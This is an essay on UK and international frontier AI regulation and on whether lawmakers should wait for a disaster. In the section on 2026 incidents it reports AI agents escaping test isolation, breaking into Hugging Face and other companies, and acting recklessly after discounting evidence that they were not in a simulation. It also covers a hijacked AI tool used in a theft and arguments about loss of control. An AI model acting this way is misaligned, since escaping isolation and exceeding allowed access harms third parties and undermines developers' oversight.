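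Other supporters of regulation disagree with ControlAI about who should enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute argued that companies would trust the AI Security Institute less if it became their regulator. Ritchie suggests keeping the institute and the regulator separate and limiting the information they can share, as Britain does in financial services. He and his earlier co-authors had proposed a regulator that would set broad duties on safety, cybersecurity and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them. Their scheme might apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times ControlAI's threshold.

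### Europe, California and New York

The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

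Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, before releasing a model, a developer normally sends the Commission a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission to accept it. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The arrangement resembles Britain's safety reports for chemical sites.

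In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that lawmakers should look beyond harm that had already happened, and could also use simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries. The report did not endorse any bill, but it favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, includes all three.

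California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Of the nine British disasters from Windscale to Grenfell Tower compared earlier, only Piper Alpha, Hillsborough and Grenfell killed more than 50 people, although SB 53's threshold also includes serious injuries. California's legislators were therefore trying to prevent an accident larger than most of the ones that changed British law.

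Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. Offshore operators must also follow their own safety cases, but in California no regulator has to accept the framework first.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though developers would have judged for themselves whether a model posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

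| Law | Frontier models covered | Regulator's approval before release | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 training calculations | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | Duties began in August 2025, powers to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, with most duties on companies earning over $500 million a year | No | Took effect in January 2026 |
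| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Lawmakers therefore did not need an AI disaster to impose disclosure duties. These duties burden companies much less than an approval regime would, because companies can release a model while officials read the documents. They are also easier for the regulator, which does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough.

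### Exceptions to the pattern

China is the main exception. Since August 2023, it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the rules this is a filing, but in practice officials test the models, and a company cannot launch until they are satisfied. China therefore has an approval regime, which it adopted without an AI disaster. But the regime's main purpose is to control political and social content, and it does not cover models that a company develops or uses only internally. It shows that a government can impose prior approval on AI when it already wants to control what the technology produces.

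The EU also requires independent checks before companies can sell some AI products, such as certain medical devices. These checks concern a particular use, so a developer can release a general-purpose model without them.

The United States is a less clear exception. Ritchie reports that in 2026 the American government stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model. The government could evidently restrict a frontier model without a licensing law, but it did so after the model's release and according to users' nationality, so this was not a system of prior approval.

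### Why Britain did less

Europe, California and New York passed disclosure laws without a disaster. The lack of one therefore cannot explain why Britain has no such law, but it could help explain why Britain has no approval regime.

Concern for economic growth is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Ministers of both parties said that early regulation could harm innovation, and Labour made growth its first priority. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may also have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Unlike the makers of self-driving cars, AI companies could already sell their products in Britain, so a frontier AI law would have given them new duties and little in return.

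Relations with Washington may also have mattered. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, a few months before the expected bill failed to appear, and his administration might have seen British rules for American models as overreach. But ministers were also promoting their growth plan at the time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which consideration mattered more.

Britain has a harder time regulating frontier developers because most are based abroad and can decide not to offer their models in Britain, whereas an oil company cannot move a North Sea field. Leaving Europe would cost them more because its market is larger. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was still warning that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). That risk is a weaker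 argument against disclosure rules that match those in Europe or California, because the companies already have to comply with those rules.

The methods for judging AI safety are also immature. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that researchers had not settled how to evaluate models, and that ministers could not easily turn every voluntary promise into law. Buhl and colleagues expected regulators to need time to build the capacity to review safety cases. HSE had a similar problem after Flixborough, when many of the hazard surveys it tried out were too poor to assess. These problems are a good reason to hesitate before requiring companies to have their safety cases accepted by a regulator, but a company can report an incident or publish its test results without a settled method for proving a model safe.

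Lack of public support is a poor explanation. Ritchie cites a December 2025 poll in which 89 per cent of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator, but concedes that AI safety was not yet a leading subject when politicians spoke to voters on their doorsteps. People can support a law in a poll without caring enough to make ministers pass it.

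## The AI incidents of 2026 and Britain's response

In May 2026 British ministers had no plans for further AI regulation, but in October they asked Parliament for powers over the companies that develop AI models. In between, models built by four American companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Whether AI has had a catastrophe depends partly on what people count as one. Nobody died in the break-ins, so they hardly resemble Piper Alpha or Grenfell Tower. But in late October thieves stole $6.3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by hijacking an AI tool, and families had by then been suing chatbot companies over suicides for two years.

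### Models that broke out of tests

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards so that the tests would reveal their full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents also compromised part of its own research infrastructure.

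Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that everything around them was a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate case. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

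A railway engineer would call these near misses, because a safeguard failed without causing serious harm. The signalling failures at Oxted in 1985 were a similar warning before the Clapham crash. Developers rely on isolation when they deliberately let a model attempt something dangerous. A developer who argues in a safety case that such a test is safe because the model cannot reach the outside world now needs evidence that the isolation works.

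Four companies admitted to break-ins within about three months. Such failures may have been common, or OpenAI's disclosure may have led the others to search their own records. Britain had no law requiring AI developers to report these incidents, so there may have been others.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). After an investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

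People planned this crime, unlike the break-ins during tests. Whether it was an AI disaster depends on what would have happened without the tool. If the thieves could have taken over an ordinary program with the same access, AI made little difference to the loss. If they succeeded only because they could prompt the tool to do something an ordinary program would not do, AI was one of the causes. Segal's account fits either possibility.

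### Deaths blamed on chatbots

The deaths that people most often attribute to AI are suicides. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, and it announced its bankruptcy that October. Because those cases settled, the courts did not have to decide whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

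Statistics would not easily settle the question either. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, and more than a billion people use AI. At that rate, about 90,000 AI users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1 per cent, they would cause about 900 more deaths a year, more than five times the toll of Piper Alpha. But suicide rates vary by more than 1 per cent from year to year for other reasons, so that rise would be hard to detect, as would a 1 per cent fall if chatbots helped people in distress.

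In a lawsuit, judges and juries can examine what a chatbot told one person and decide whether the company was at fault, but they cannot measure the chatbot's effect on everyone else. Any wider harm would be as scattered as the deaths from asbestos disease.

### How the incidents compare with industrial disasters

The two industrial disasters below killed far more people at once than any known AI incident, and in both cases investigators had a company in Britain to question.

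| Event | Deaths | Financial loss | Sudden and visible | Cause | Responsible company in Britain | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, 1974 | 28 | Works destroyed, nearly 2,000 buildings damaged | Yes | Badly designed bypass pipe | Yes | Yes |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | About £1.7 billion, insured | Yes | Gas condensate leak after a pump restart | Yes | Yes |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | None known | No large loss disclosed | Sudden, but visible only after disclosure | Models escaped isolation | Mostly not | No |
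| Binance theft, 2026 | None known | $6.3 billion | Yes | Thieves, with a hijacked AI tool | No | No |
| Chatbot lawsuits, from 2024 | Several alleged | Not the main harm | No | Disputed | No | No |

The Binance thieves took about as much as insurers lost on Piper Alpha, which would be roughly £5 billion at 2026 prices. This comparison slightly overstates the theft's financial harm, because the theft moved wealth to new owners instead of destroying it, and investigators sometimes recover stolen cryptocurrency.

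The two groups differ more sharply in visibility. Everyone near Flixborough knew about the explosion at once, and the works could not have kept it secret. The public learned about the break-ins only when the companies chose to disclose them, and Anthropic's disclosures took six weeks. There were no photographs of damage like those Birkland found so important after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Readers also had to know what an isolated test was to understand why its failure mattered.

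Jurisdiction is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have offices in London but develop most of their models in the United States. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. A British inquiry could therefore have compelled at least some of its staff to give evidence about Google's intrusions. Ministers announced no such inquiry, whereas Cecil Parkinson set one up within a week of Piper Alpha.

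California's SB 53 provides a stricter comparison because it sets a numerical threshold. A frontier model must contribute, in one of the ways the law lists, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Binance theft was more than six times the financial threshold, but whether a frontier model contributed in one of those ways depends on facts about the tool. The theft would not count if the tool ran on a small model or if the thieves directed every important step themselves. It might count if a frontier model carried out part of the attack without meaningful human oversight. The theft clearly qualifies on a looser reading that asks only whether AI played some part in a loss above $1 billion.

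The break-ins, in which an AI model attacked a company without human direction after escaping its developer's control, are very close to what California's legislators had in mind, but the companies disclosed nothing approaching $1 billion of damage. The chatbot deaths do not qualify, because each was a separate incident and a conversation with a distressed user is not on the list. Their total might eventually exceed 50, but only if courts or researchers could establish that chatbots caused them.

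The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, which would exclude everything in the table. It would also exclude every British disaster from Windscale to Grenfell, so it is a poor guide to when Parliament will act. The claim that AI has had no comparable catastrophe is correct for deaths in a single event but doubtful for financial losses. It also gives little indication of how close the summer's near misses came to something worse.

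### Parliament after the summer

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and on the 20th Kanishka Narayan became the minister for AI, with the right to attend cabinet. The change of prime minister makes it harder to tell how much influence the incidents had, since Burnham might have given AI more attention anyway.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is the clearest evidence that the Hugging Face break-in itself drew a response. She asked what the government thought the break-in meant for AI safety, what reporting rules applied, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and she wanted answers within two weeks.

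She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In 1980, two members of the Burgoyne committee worried about similar ties between the offshore oil industry and its regulator.

On the day of Onwurah's letter, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were already exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

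On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed a much wider law in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The summer's incidents cannot have prompted the proposal, because the committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and finished taking evidence before many of the year's prominent AI events. The report deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

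The human rights committee wanted an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It objected that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the weaker organisations that used their systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. A regulator created for these purposes might never have examined a break-in during a developer's private test.

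On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead on regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

Narayan gave a partial answer four days later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. The announcement explicitly covered loss of control, meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It also promised work on how companies could identify and report near misses, and on how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies the state usually prepares for. "We will legislate wherever necessary,"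 Narayan said. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he did not propose a law to stop them from doing so.

On 13 October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Its chairman, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records.

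Like a public inquiry, this session brought critics, companies and officials together in public, but the witnesses appeared for only one day. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha had 13 months to examine one event, and could establish what had happened before deciding what the law should be.

### The new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers tabled their amendment on 19 October. They had introduced the Bill in November 2025, well before the break-ins, to update the cyber security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Ministers would consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation.

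*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives the fullest description of the new powers. According to Smith, the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. Smith objected that ministers had added such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

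The clause would apply to AI developers through their customers. If an electricity company relied on an AI model, for example, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" to an essential service and so come under the Bill. Smith concludes that ministers could regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The companies could be based anywhere, but this conclusion makes the clause sound broader than it is, because it might not cover a developer whose models no essential service used. Penalties would also be hard to collect from a company with no staff or property in Britain.

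The Bill as a whole relies heavily on reporting. Under its general rules for cyber incidents, a regulated organisation would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would also cover incidents that weakened a system's security without interrupting the service, so a near miss like the break-in at Hugging Face could fall under it if it happened to a regulated organisation in Britain. Data centres and some technology suppliers would also have to tell affected customers, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains.

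None of these powers would require a developer to get a British regulator's approval before training, releasing or selling a model. The power to inspect and test is closer to a factory inspector's ordinary powers than to HSE's power to accept or reject an offshore safety case. Ministers could perhaps use secondary legislation to require tests before an electricity company adopted a model, but that would cover only one use of the model.

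The Bill was close to becoming law by early December. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent.

### Ten gaps and a power to stop

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. They refer to recent incidents in which agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". The committee, whose members come from three parties, argued that economic growth depended on safety, because businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust. This argument directly answered ministers who had delayed legislation for the sake of growth.

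The committee identified ten gaps in British law. Most of them have a counterpart in the offshore regime.

| Gap in frontier AI law | Nearest offshore equivalent |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | The "reasonably practicable" test |
| Legal power to get access to models | Inspectors' power to enter and examine an installation |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent audits of the management system |
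| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Procedures in the safety case that the operator must follow |
| Evidence of safety before release | The safety case |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Lists of incidents that companies must report |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to suspend a safety case |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Liability and redress | Prosecution and claims for compensation |
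| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection of safety representatives from dismissal |

Irreversible release has no offshore equivalent, because an oil company can always shut down a platform. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. A regulator that later found a danger could order the developer to stop distributing the model but could not retrieve the copies. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, who were publishing the weights of increasingly capable models. Only a check before publication could work for these models, but their developers are outside British jurisdiction.

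The "power to stop" would matter most for the others. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute leaves open what happens when the institute and a company disagree. A power to restrict or halt deployment would give the government the final decision.

The committee's programme would amount to an approval regime only if developers had to submit evidence and wait for a favourable decision before releasing a model. If they could release it after submitting evidence, and the government could intervene if it found that evidence seriously inadequate, Britain would have something like its rules for chemical sites. An emergency power to withdraw a model would not amount to an approval regime either, because the model would stay on sale until officials had a reason to act.

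The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the goal-setting duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It wanted this duty alongside targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It accepted that a domestic law could not deal with every danger, because firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, developed most of the leading models.

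### Reynolds's case against a British law

On 30 November, Burnham moved closer to the committee's position when he answered questions from senior MPs. He put forward four principles, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said humans should be able to control AI at every level, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers managed those risks, perhaps from inside the companies, and governments should try to get as much benefit from AI as they could. Burnham wanted these principles to start an international discussion during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but he did not promise a British law to enforce them.

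Byrne asked whether companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading developers and that some were worried enough about the pace of progress to want governments to intervene.

A week later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. He said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds argued that Britain could not on its own slow down the competition between the United States and China. He also feared losing access to the newest models, and said that rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as companies with no rules. Constantin reports that he opposed making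 independent tests before release a legal duty, which he considered counter-productive.

Part of this argument is hard to dispute. Models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, so a law requiring approval only before a model went on sale in Britain would not have prevented the break-in. A British regulator could have demanded better isolation as a condition of sale, but a company that found the condition too burdensome could have sold its model elsewhere.

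Officials feared in particular that a new regulator might jeopardise the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, which companies grant because they trust the institute. According to Constantin, the institute found that two OpenAI tools had completed its hardest hacking test in five hours. Without that access, ministers would have depended on OpenAI's own account. The Tony Blair Institute had made a similar argument in 2024 for keeping the AI Security Institute separate from a regulator. That argument supports having a separate regulator more than it supports having no law.

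The evidence that regulation reduces Britain's access to AI models is modest. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between the two figures, it would have affected 4 releases in every 100, and other European rules probably explain some of those. But a count of releases does not show how long the delays lasted or how important the models were, and it cannot be used to predict what companies would do if a regulator could refuse approval.

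Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The offshore regime works in much the same way. A drilling rig built in South Korea needs an accepted safety case before it can operate in British waters, and HSE needs no authority over the shipyard to require one. Byrne's argument is strongest for conditions that a company can meet easily, such as reporting incidents. It is weaker for strict testing requirements, because an AI company, unlike an oil company, can stay out of Britain.

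Some of the companies Reynolds hoped to keep were asking for regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published that month, cites the "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI wants public institutions to have a stronger role in evaluating models before deployment. These statements weaken the claim that any legal duty would drive companies away, but they don't show that the companies would accept a duty found only in British law. OpenAI asked specifically for rules harmonised across governments. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had also called for testing before release to become the norm, though not necessarily compulsory in Britain.

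Reynolds's position also seems at odds with his own government's amendment. As business secretary, he argued that a legal duty to test could be self-defeating, yet ministers wanted the power to make some developers test their models. The two positions may be compatible, because the amendment concerns suppliers to essential services, while Reynolds was discussing a duty on every frontier model before release. Even so, a developer deciding whether to offer a model in Britain would have to consider the risk of facing either requirement.

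### Focusing events for a reporting law

The break-ins only partly meet the definition of a focusing event. They were sudden, and they showed the public and politicians a danger that had seemed hypothetical. But they did little known harm, and people learned of them in stages from the companies responsible. They qualify more strongly by Birkland's usual measure, which is how far a subject rises on the political agenda. Onwurah named the Hugging Face incident in her letter, Byrne's committee referred to agents escaping from tests, and Microsoft used recent incidents to argue for compulsory testing.

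In his evidence to MPs in November, Burnham relied less on the break-ins than on a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. Its scientists warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could become too capable for people to control. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is more than six times the monthly average for those six months, although some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

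Kingdon thought statistics like these could open a policy window. The figures and the change of prime minister both make it difficult to say what ministers would have done if no model had escaped from a test. Byrne and Onwurah would probably have pressed for regulation in any case, and the human rights committee was already preparing its report.

The content of the amendment is better evidence of the incidents' influence than its timing. In May, Baroness Lloyd had defended a policy of regulating AI where people used it. In October, ministers sought powers to inspect and test the companies that developed the models, and they were considering near misses and loss of control. Those were natural subjects to choose after a summer of break-ins. A government responding only to its hopes for the G20, or to the human rights committee's concerns, would have had less reason to choose them, so the incidents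 probably shaped the amendment and may have brought it forward.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was also available at the right moment. Ministers could add a clause to legislation that already dealt with attacks on computers, much as they had built on existing safety cases after Ladbroke Grove, without finding parliamentary time for a new AI Bill or designing a regulator. The choice of Bill also influenced the form of the response, because incident reports and inspections fitted much more naturally into a cyber security law than a licence to train or release a model would have.

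The Binance theft cannot have caused the amendment, which ministers had already tabled. Neither Burnham's four principles nor Reynolds's argument depended on the theft, despite its size. The victim was a foreign company and the suspected thieves worked for a foreign state, so British ministers could treat the theft as a crime to investigate instead of a failure of their own regulation. The chatbot lawsuits were even less likely to produce a licensing system for frontier models, because they alleged harm from how companies designed and supervised a product for the public.

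By 6 December Reynolds knew about the break-ins, the theft and the warnings from the government's scientists. He still opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, which would have been less demanding than an approval regime.

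## Whether AI regulation should wait for a disaster

Constantin reported that Jonathan Reynolds opposed a British frontier AI law because he thought no country could solve the problem alone. That objection would be just as strong after a catastrophe, so it has no bearing on when governments should act. People who argue about timing often discuss "warning shots", harmful but survivable events that alert people to a larger danger. Some would delay strict rules until the evidence of harm is clearer. Others fear that the first clear evidence will be a catastrophe that nobody can reverse or that people misunderstand.

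In 2021 the technology researcher Mario Herger wrote that nobody would make AI safety a priority until AI killed thousands of people or stole hundreds of billions of euros. He called this an "AI Pearl Harbor" (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously*). Europe and California have since brought in AI safety laws without such a disaster, so Herger's prediction was too strong, though it could still be right about approval regimes.

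### The case for going slowly

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that the government should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost any amount on its ability to regulate later. They reason that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its abilities or dangers. They reject a licensing system that would allow companies to develop only systems already proven safe.

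The main argument for waiting is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best reasoning models, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the bill would still probably have missed a model its sponsors cared about, and changing the threshold would have required another bill.

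These examples are a better argument against fixed thresholds than against early law. A duty to cut risk as far as reasonably practicable has no threshold that could become outdated. Waiting for an accident does not guarantee a well-designed law either. After the Sea Gem rig sank, officials spent years writing detailed offshore rules, and Lord Cullen later concluded that such rules were poorly suited to the industry.

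Radical optionality would also require far more of Britain than doing nothing. Winter and Bullock want developers to report to the government and publish their safety policies, and they want independent auditors to check both the policies and whether companies follow them. They also want whistleblowers protected and the government to hire many more technical experts. Because these preparations take years, they think a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Britain is ahead on expertise, since the AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out, the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. It has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or learning of an incident. A minister who accepted the argument for optionality would have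 to support a reporting law now, while opposing a requirement that developers get their safety cases accepted.

One worry is that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that officials cannot easily abuse reporting rules or testing programmes, and that elected politicians should supervise them. The opposite danger seems at least as serious in Britain, where ministers who fear losing AI companies could keep preparing indefinitely because there will always be more to learn. Winter and Bullock mention one possible remedy, a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Parliament could, for example, require prior approval once a model passed a particular test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Choosing the test would still involve a prediction, but ministers would find it harder to postpone the decision.

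### Bad laws from the wrong crisis

A crisis can produce hasty law. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht fears that the first AI scandal to reach the front pages could concern something like deepfakes. Politicians would take sides and pass laws, then find it hard to start again when a more serious danger appeared. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. France had recognised the threat from Germany but prepared for another First World War, and in 1940 the German army went round the line.

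Leicht criticises the hope, common among people who work on AI policy, that a crisis will make their favourite proposal popular. He does not conclude that governments should wait. A hurried and badly aimed law is more likely if nobody has prepared a better one.

Leicht also doubts that a useful crisis will come. If safeguards stop amateurs but not well-funded groups, the first successful attack might be enormous, with no smaller ones before it. An AI-assisted cyberattack could look like an ordinary one until investigators finished their work, long after the public had lost interest. He argues that near misses rarely make national headlines or change policy. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against this last claim, since they killed nobody and probably still shaped a government amendment. But the amendment concerned inspection and testing, so Leicht could still be right that near misses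 rarely lead to more demanding laws.

### A catastrophe that nobody can reverse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt frontier AI development, argue against waiting for a disaster. They write in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to respond. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could blame the terrorist and say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

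Yudkowsky and Soares offer Covid as a precedent. Biologists had warned for years that research to make viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused Covid. The possibility alone might have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction.

They also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967 because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace a model's unwanted behaviour to its causes in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. An AI inquiry modelled on Cullen's could therefore establish who had ignored a warning, but perhaps not why the model had acted as it did.

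No past event can confirm the claim that the first serious loss of control would be permanent. The break-ins are some evidence that models misbehave while people can still stop them, but they do not show that a much more capable model would also misbehave early enough to be stopped. Winter and Bullock accept that even a small chance of extinction matters, but reply that AI could also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue elsewhere if democracies restricted it.

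Both sides are weighing the same quantities. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance that an irreversible catastrophe comes before any useful warning, r is the share of that risk an early law would remove, L is the loss, and C is the full cost of the law, including any benefits of AI that it delays. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, r is 1 in 100, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The law would then save 80,000 lives on average. That would justify a considerable cost, but all the inputs are guesses. For Britain the most doubtful is r, which could be close to zero if foreign developers ignored the law or simply left.

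### What a warning shot has to achieve

A survivable disaster changes policy only under fairly demanding conditions. It has to happen, and early enough for governments to respond. People have to notice it, which is easier if it is sudden and vivid, and it has to surprise them enough to change their minds. They must also blame AI and want to restrain its development rather than invest more in it. Finally, someone must have a workable response ready.

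Suppose that criminals use an AI agent to cut off electricity to a British city for three days in January.

| Condition | Would the power cut meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausibly. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 without such tools |
| Early enough | Probably, if the agent was far from uncontrollable |
| Vivid | Yes. Homes would be cold and hospitals would run on generators |
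| Sudden | Yes, unless smaller attacks had already made power cuts familiar |
| Surprising | Doubtful. Security experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Blamed on AI | Uncertain. Investigators might need months to establish what the agent did |
| Turns people against unrestricted development | Doubtful. Electricity companies would want better AI to defend themselves |
| Response ready | Partly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers reporting and inspection, but not licensing |

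Three days without power would draw more public attention than the sophistication of the attack that caused it. The Ukrainian power cut lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021, hackers attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in the United States but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the fuel shortages that followed made the attack famous.

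The British power cut would therefore get plenty of attention, but it would probably lead to stricter security rules for electricity companies rather than a law on training or releasing frontier models. Nobody has tested these conditions against a full list of disasters, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses in a scenario than for predicting its outcome.

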